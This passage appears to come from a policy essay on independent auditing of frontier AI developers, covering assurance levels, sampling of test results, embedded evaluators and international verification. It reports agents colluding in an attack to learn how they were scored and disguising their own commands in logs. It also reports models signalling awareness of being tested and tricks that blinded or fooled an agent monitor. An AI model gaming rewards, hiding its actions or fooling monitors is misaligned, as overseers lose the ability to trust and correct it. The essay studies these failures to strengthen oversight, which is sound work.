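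Test scores may also be becoming less useful for this purpose. In *Claude Opus 5*, a review of the card for that earlier model, thezvi complained that the tests of autonomy were "fully saturated", meaning that models already scored near the maximum, and that Anthropic was relying on impressions instead. He found this fault by reading the card, but he would have needed to see what Anthropic's staff saw to judge whether their impressions were right.

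The internal measures are the hardest for outsiders to confirm. They would need Anthropic's records to know how it measures the pace of development, which months it included and whether it tried other measures that gave a higher figure. The *Risk Report* also says that Anthropic had recently updated its threshold for automated AI research, so anyone comparing this finding with earlier ones has to check that all the findings use the same test.

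Even complete records might not settle the question, because Anthropic's claim is about acceleration caused by AI. The pace of work might triple in a year when the company also hires more researchers and buys more computers. If the extra people and computers account for a factor of 1.6, AI accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.9, and the company is below the threshold. If they account for a factor of only 1.4, AI accounts for about 2.1, and the company is above it. An auditor with every file could repeat both calculations and would still have to decide which was right, just as OFCCP would have had to decide whether a contractor should control for grade.

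## How could an AI developer's analysis be made testable?

Much of the evidence behind Anthropic's claims about Claude Opus 5.5 was in the company's own records, where outsiders could not check it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent auditors confidential access to such records and to the related models, computers and staff. The auditors would check a developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with accepted standards.

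They want auditors to look at the whole company, because a good result for one model can mislead people about the rest. A developer might have a well-guarded public chatbot and a more capable internal research model that has access to the company's servers. A completely accurate audit of the chatbot could miss the larger danger from the research model. One of the models in the Hugging Face attack was an internal model of this kind.

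### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four "AI Assurance Levels", which differ mainly in how far the auditor has to take the company's word.

| Level | Length | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Versions of one system through an API, and some internal documents | Most of what the company says about itself | $300,000 to $600,000 |
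| 2, moderate | Months | Some of the models' internal workings, samples of logs, and staff in several departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Years | All models in full, and the right to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
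| 4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus hardware checks and surprise inspections by several teams | That nobody has found a way to cheat that experts had not foreseen | Several million dollars a year |

METR's ten days with Opus 5.5 were close to level 1 but narrower in scope. At level 2, an auditor repeats some of the company's own tests, so it can catch a developer that reported only the favourable ones. Level 3 should expose most concealment, but Brundage and colleagues concede that it would not satisfy someone who thinks the company would take any chance to cheat. Only level 4 is meant to catch a company that is determined to deceive and has ample resources to do so.

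They recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 soon for the leading ones. In their summary, they describe levels 3 and 4 as not yet feasible, but later they call level 3 "very difficult" and only level 4 infeasible. They thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon. For now, a regulator cannot order an audit that would reliably expose a skilled fraud.

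An audit can also go out of date within days. Each conclusion should therefore apply only to a stated model version, set of safeguards and set of uses, and lapse when any of them changes. If a developer gave an audited agent a new tool, such as the ability to send email, the auditor would have to reassess the agent.

### Repeating a sample of the results

Suppose a developer reports 200 test results and 10 of them are materially wrong, meaning wrong enough to change a conclusion. An auditor does not have to repeat all 200 to discover that something is amiss. If it picks *n* results at random, and a repeat always reveals an error, the chance that it misses all 10 is

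C(190, *n*) / C(200, *n*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*.

| Results repeated | Chance of finding at least one of 10 errors | Chance of finding a single error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 41% | 5% |
| 20 | 66% | 10% |
| 50 | 95% | 25% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 50% |

Sampling works well for detecting a report that is careless throughout, but it can easily miss a single false result. The auditor should always repeat the tests behind the few results that matter most, such as whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon, and sample the rest. OFCCP refused to review a random sample of contractors partly because of the work involved, but repeating 50 tests is much less work than repeating 200.

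A repeat won't always reveal an error, because an AI model's answers vary from run to run. If the auditor recognises a wrong result only half the time, the chance of finding at least one error in 50 repeats falls from 95% to about 74%.

Omitted results are a worse problem for sampling. If the developer ran 230 tests and dropped the 30 with the worst results, the auditor could repeat all of the other 200 and find nothing wrong. With a complete log of the tests, the auditor would see, without repeating any, that 30 were missing from the analysis.

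The auditor then has to know that the log is complete. The developer's computers could record each test automatically when it starts, in a form that staff cannot edit later. The auditor could also compare the log with records of computing time. If the logged tests account for 40,000 hours on the developer's chips and the records show 46,000, the developer would have to explain the other 6,000.

AI agents may tamper with the logs too. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), its report on the Hugging Face attack, found that agents disguised some of their own commands in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The disguises were small, but the agents had worked hard to learn how to make them. Logs therefore have to be stored where neither the staff nor the agents can tamper with them.

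### Which faults can each tool expose?

A developer can change its standards after it sees the results. Suppose it plans to add safeguards if a model completes 20% of a set of hacking tasks, and the model completes 24%. It could raise the threshold to 30%, or drop some tasks as unrealistic. If it had recorded its tasks, method and threshold beforehand, anyone could see the change. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same rule for outside testers. Testers could depart from their recorded plan, but would have to justify each change and report unplanned tests separately. A recorded plan doesn't show that the threshold was sensible. A developer could also try the tests in private before recording its plan, though the complete log would show those earlier runs.

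Tests that the developer has never seen can reveal that it trained its model to do well on familiar ones. If a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests in a published test and 80% in a new one of similar difficulty, the published score is weak evidence of its safety. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to look at, keep or train on an auditor's questions without permission. To check that promise, the auditor could hide a distinctive string of characters in the test files. If a later model can complete the string, the developer probably trained it on those files.

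An auditor can also check whether the developer's tests can find problems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic model called "Hacker-Opus" that was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment in it, so a clean result from the same tests on another model is weaker evidence than it looks.

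An auditor with direct access to models and records can check whether the developer tested the model it actually uses, with the same safeguards. Versions saved during training can also reveal problems that are no longer visible later. While OpenAI was training its o3 model, the share of cases in which the model wrote that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%, according to Charnock and colleagues. They warn that a model may stop writing such things before training ends, so a tester who sees only the finished model could miss the change.

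Interviews are the best way to find a gap between a company's policy and what its staff do. A policy may require a person to review every alert about an agent's behaviour, but the person on duty may explain that she gets 300 alerts a day and closes most of them unread. Lord Cullen's inquiry found a similar gap on the Piper Alpha oil platform.

Employees may also know about problems that an auditor would never think to ask about, such as a test that managers told them to delete. Brundage and colleagues suggest protected channels for reporting such problems and rewards for people who disclose serious concealment. Protection matters because employees can lose their jobs. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according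 to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders. An outsider cannot tell which account is right, but such fear would deprive an auditor of one of its best sources.

Penalties for false statements give the people who sign a reason to question their staff closely, though they do not reveal faults by themselves. They work best when the statement is specific. Prosecutors would struggle to prove that "our testing was thorough" is false, but a single missing test would disprove an executive's signed statement that the log lists every test of the model since 1 March.

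A developer could still defeat these tools by refusing access. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to assume the worst when a company refuses without a good reason. Kalkar and colleagues would let a tester conclude that it had too little evidence, and would require the tester to publish what it could not assess. Under either rule, a developer would face consequences for refusing access, which contractors never did for claiming privilege.

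### What have outside evaluators tried so far?

The least intrusive approach is to review what a developer has written. In 2025 METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on whether its models might sabotage people's work. METR agreed that the risk was very low but doubted some of the argument and evidence.

METR went further in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer, meaning one in which outsiders work inside the company with access like an employee's. The METR tester found several faults:

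- By changing a single setting, an agent's activity could pass as coming from another source, so the monitor was much less likely to check it.
- A bug left the monitor blind to helper agents that the main agent had started.
- Simple tricks reliably persuaded the monitor to ignore bad behaviour.

METR described the first fault as "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's systems. This is the clearest evidence that access matters, since no one could have found the fault by reading a safety report. METR does not mention any check of whether Anthropic's staff acted on the alerts the monitor did raise.

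The investigation of the Hugging Face attack was larger. OpenAI let in two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how a program would score their work.

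The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They used the second visit to clear up how OpenAI had assembled the data. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied a fuller set of transcripts because the investigators had pointed out gaps. They also learned then that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of the agents' project, was the name of an agent. If they had read the files only once, they would have published that mistake.

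OpenAI set the investigation's scope, which left out the company's own inquiry and its planned fixes. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not run the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also could not read all the transcripts themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to "often-unreliable" AI agents.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed only 30 direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, down from over 100 in the private version. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted.

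METR took no payment, although it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. It also disclosed that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. The disclosure is to METR's credit, but it shows that an unpaid evaluator can still depend on a developer, because an evaluator that can investigate only by invitation has a reason to be tactful.

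METR later said that a thorough investigation of such incidents would require investigators to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples of the same behaviour, The Decoder reports. Investigators at OpenAI did not have all of this access.

### What happened to the promise of embedded evaluators?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company permanently, and OpenAI's Sam Altman then made a similar promise. Charnock and colleagues recommend that such evaluators work continuously, see what comparable employees see, and publish a detailed report at least every three months. The developer could remove sensitive details but not unwelcome findings, and the evaluators would say whether the removals affected their conclusions.

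Anthropic chose Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. The group has a good case, because Accenture could lose much more than an evaluation contract if its findings embarrassed Anthropic. Anthropic was also discussing trials with non-profits that would use their own money.

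The right to publish became the main dispute. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". But on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Three days later, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it already knew would decide what to publish, while it kept the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI denied seeking to approve whole reports and said that it removes only confidential information.

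Anthropic's distinction between new and other evaluators is awkward for a regulator, because a company could keep its right of approval by repeatedly choosing new ones. It would be safer to give every evaluator the same rights and limit what a new one may see until it has proved it can keep secrets.

On 15 October Anthropic promised evaluators "enough access to meaningfully evaluate risks", which Kalkar and colleagues reasonably call vague. OpenAI said that month that it was still finalising its contracts. No embedded evaluator had yet published a report under these pledges.

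### Should licensed organisations or governments do the testing?

An independent verification organisation is a licensed body of experts that checks whether an AI system meets set requirements. California's SB 813 lets organisations apply for this status by 2028 but does not require developers to use one. Connecticut will try out up to five of these organisations, and companies that pass may use the result as supporting evidence in civil lawsuits. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months.

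Kalkar and colleagues worry that lawmakers are creating these organisations before working out who will control them. In their design, an evaluation would go as follows:

1. Lawmakers decide which uses of AI are risky enough to need one.
2. Qualified organisations submit test plans, and a fund administrator picks one. The developer can object to a conflict of interest or a lack of skill, but cannot choose.
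3. If the developer refuses to hand over information, an arbitrator makes a binding decision.
4. The organisation runs its tests and reports the results to the developer and the body that licensed it. It also issues a short public statement.
5. The fund pays for finished work, whatever the result, from compulsory fees on AI companies.
6. Regulators and courts decide what to do about the findings.

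As in the Gujarat experiment, the developer would neither choose the tester nor pay it directly. The fund would also set aside money for repeating tests, and neither the companies nor the original tester could block a repeat.

The design's weakness is its slow pace. Kalkar and colleagues note that leading developers release a new model about every two months, and they want each finding to apply only to the version tested. If bidding, arbitration and testing together took four months, the result would describe a model the developer had already replaced twice. The licensing body could avoid some of this delay by assigning a tester to a developer for a year or more, with access agreed in advance.

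Governments can also test models directly, as the UK's AI Security Institute does and the EU's AI Office may. A government has no client to lose, can demand access if the legislature gives it that power, and can use secret intelligence about what attackers are trying to do. But public pay scales make it hard to hire people whom AI companies also want, and politicians may prefer good news about a national champion or bad news about a company they dislike. For reasons like these, Kalkar and colleagues suggest keeping even the licensing body at a distance from government.

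Private organisations could do more tests and specialise, but they need the state to compel access, collect fees and act on what they find. The best arrangement is probably for licensed organisations to do most of the testing and a small government team to repeat a random sample of it.

Brundage and colleagues propose a body to oversee auditors, modelled on the US accounting oversight board. It would set standards, license auditors and punish or remove bad ones. They suggest it might also have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access as the first, which is more demanding than the accounting board's usual inspection of working papers. Much of the body's own board would come from outside AI and auditing, and several governments could appoint members, to keep it from serving the industry.

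The proposed rules for auditors start with financial conflicts of interest. Lead auditors could not own shares in the company they audit, and everyone else on the team would have to declare theirs. Audit firms could not also sell advice to that company, and their fees could not depend on the findings. They would avoid relying heavily on one client, although the usual limits in other fields, 10% or 15% of a firm's income, may be unrealistic when there are so few frontier developers. People would have to wait before moving between an auditor and a developer. At level 3 and above, someone other than the developer would have to pay for the audit.

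These rules would not prevent every kind of capture. AI evaluators and developers' safety staff often know one another and share ideas about which risks matter. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning that this could produce a "monoculture". An auditor might then be honest and financially independent but still miss the same dangers as the company. Including outside specialists on the team, such as hospital doctors for a medical system, would address this problem better than another rule about owning shares.

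### Cost, leaks and scarce expertise

Developers object that audits are expensive. An audit costing $5 million a year would take 0.025% of the revenue of a developer that brings in $20 billion a year. The cost estimates may be too low, though, since METR used $400,000 of computing on one incident in six days, about as much as Brundage and colleagues expect a whole level 1 audit to cost. Engineers also have to spend time setting up access and answering questions. But failures are expensive too. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face incident had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". The objection is stronger for small companies, which is a reason to reserve the more expensive audit levels for the developers with the most capable models.

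Leaks are a more serious worry, because an evaluator who sees how a company trains its models could take that knowledge to a rival. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators work on the company's premises and computers, take no files away, and wait before joining a competitor. They point out that US law bars some senior bank examiners, for one year, from working for a bank they have examined. An evaluator under such rules might be less of a risk than an ordinary employee who can join a competitor without waiting.

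Some precautions would damage the audit. Reuters reports that the companies and evaluators have discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work. An observer might stop an evaluator from copying a training method, but would also hear what staff say in interviews. It would make more sense to allow observers when evaluators handle secret code but not during interviews.

Skilled evaluators are scarce. If each of the 30 or so companies that received the AI Office's first requests needed five specialists for three months a year, the work would take about 38 people full time, or 150 if the audits were continuous. Brundage and colleagues want to train academic researchers, who already have many of the skills. Kalkar and colleagues would test evaluators by slipping simulated cases into their ordinary work, as some forensic laboratories do with their analysts.

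The tests also have a limit that more people would not fix. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very hard to ensure that results apply much beyond the settings of the test. An auditor should state that limit in its report, and a law that demands a clear pass or fail would discourage it from doing so.

### Could one country verify another's safety case?

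If two rival countries agreed that neither would run its most capable models without a safety case the other could check, each would suspect the other of cheating, and neither would hand over its models' weights. Brundage and colleagues think such agreements might need level 4 audits. Arms-control negotiators faced a similar problem, because the information that proves a country is keeping its promise is often what it most wants to hide.

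The host country would have to prove that the model it runs is the one it tested. It could publish a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single number. Inspectors could later compare the fingerprint with the running model without seeing the weights, if they trust the equipment that makes the comparison.

The visiting country would also want to use its own secret tests. Both sides could put their material into a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that releases only the results they have agreed to share. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this with software from the non-profit OpenMined, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

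A zero-knowledge proof might one day make the enclave unnecessary. It proves mathematically that a calculation gave a certain result, without revealing anything about the input data. A country could use one to show that a model with the published fingerprint had passed a test. Such proofs currently take too much computing to be practical for frontier models.

A developer might also train a second, hidden model. Inspectors could try to account for all the computing in a declared data centre, but even a small gap could be enough to train one. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, can do about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations in a year. If inspectors could not explain 5% of that, the missing part would be about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to train a model at six times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Methods for proving what chips were used for, and for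 checking that nobody has tampered with them, are still at the research stage.

On-site inspection is the most mature option. The International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects nuclear sites under rules that protect the host's secrets. Its inspectors may visit only agreed points, and the host can send officials with them and must consent to each inspector. Inspectors at an AI developer could interview staff, read records and watch tests under similar rules.

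Even if all of this worked, the two governments would still have to agree on which tests to use. If one side never declared a data centre, the other would have to learn of it from intelligence or from someone who worked there.
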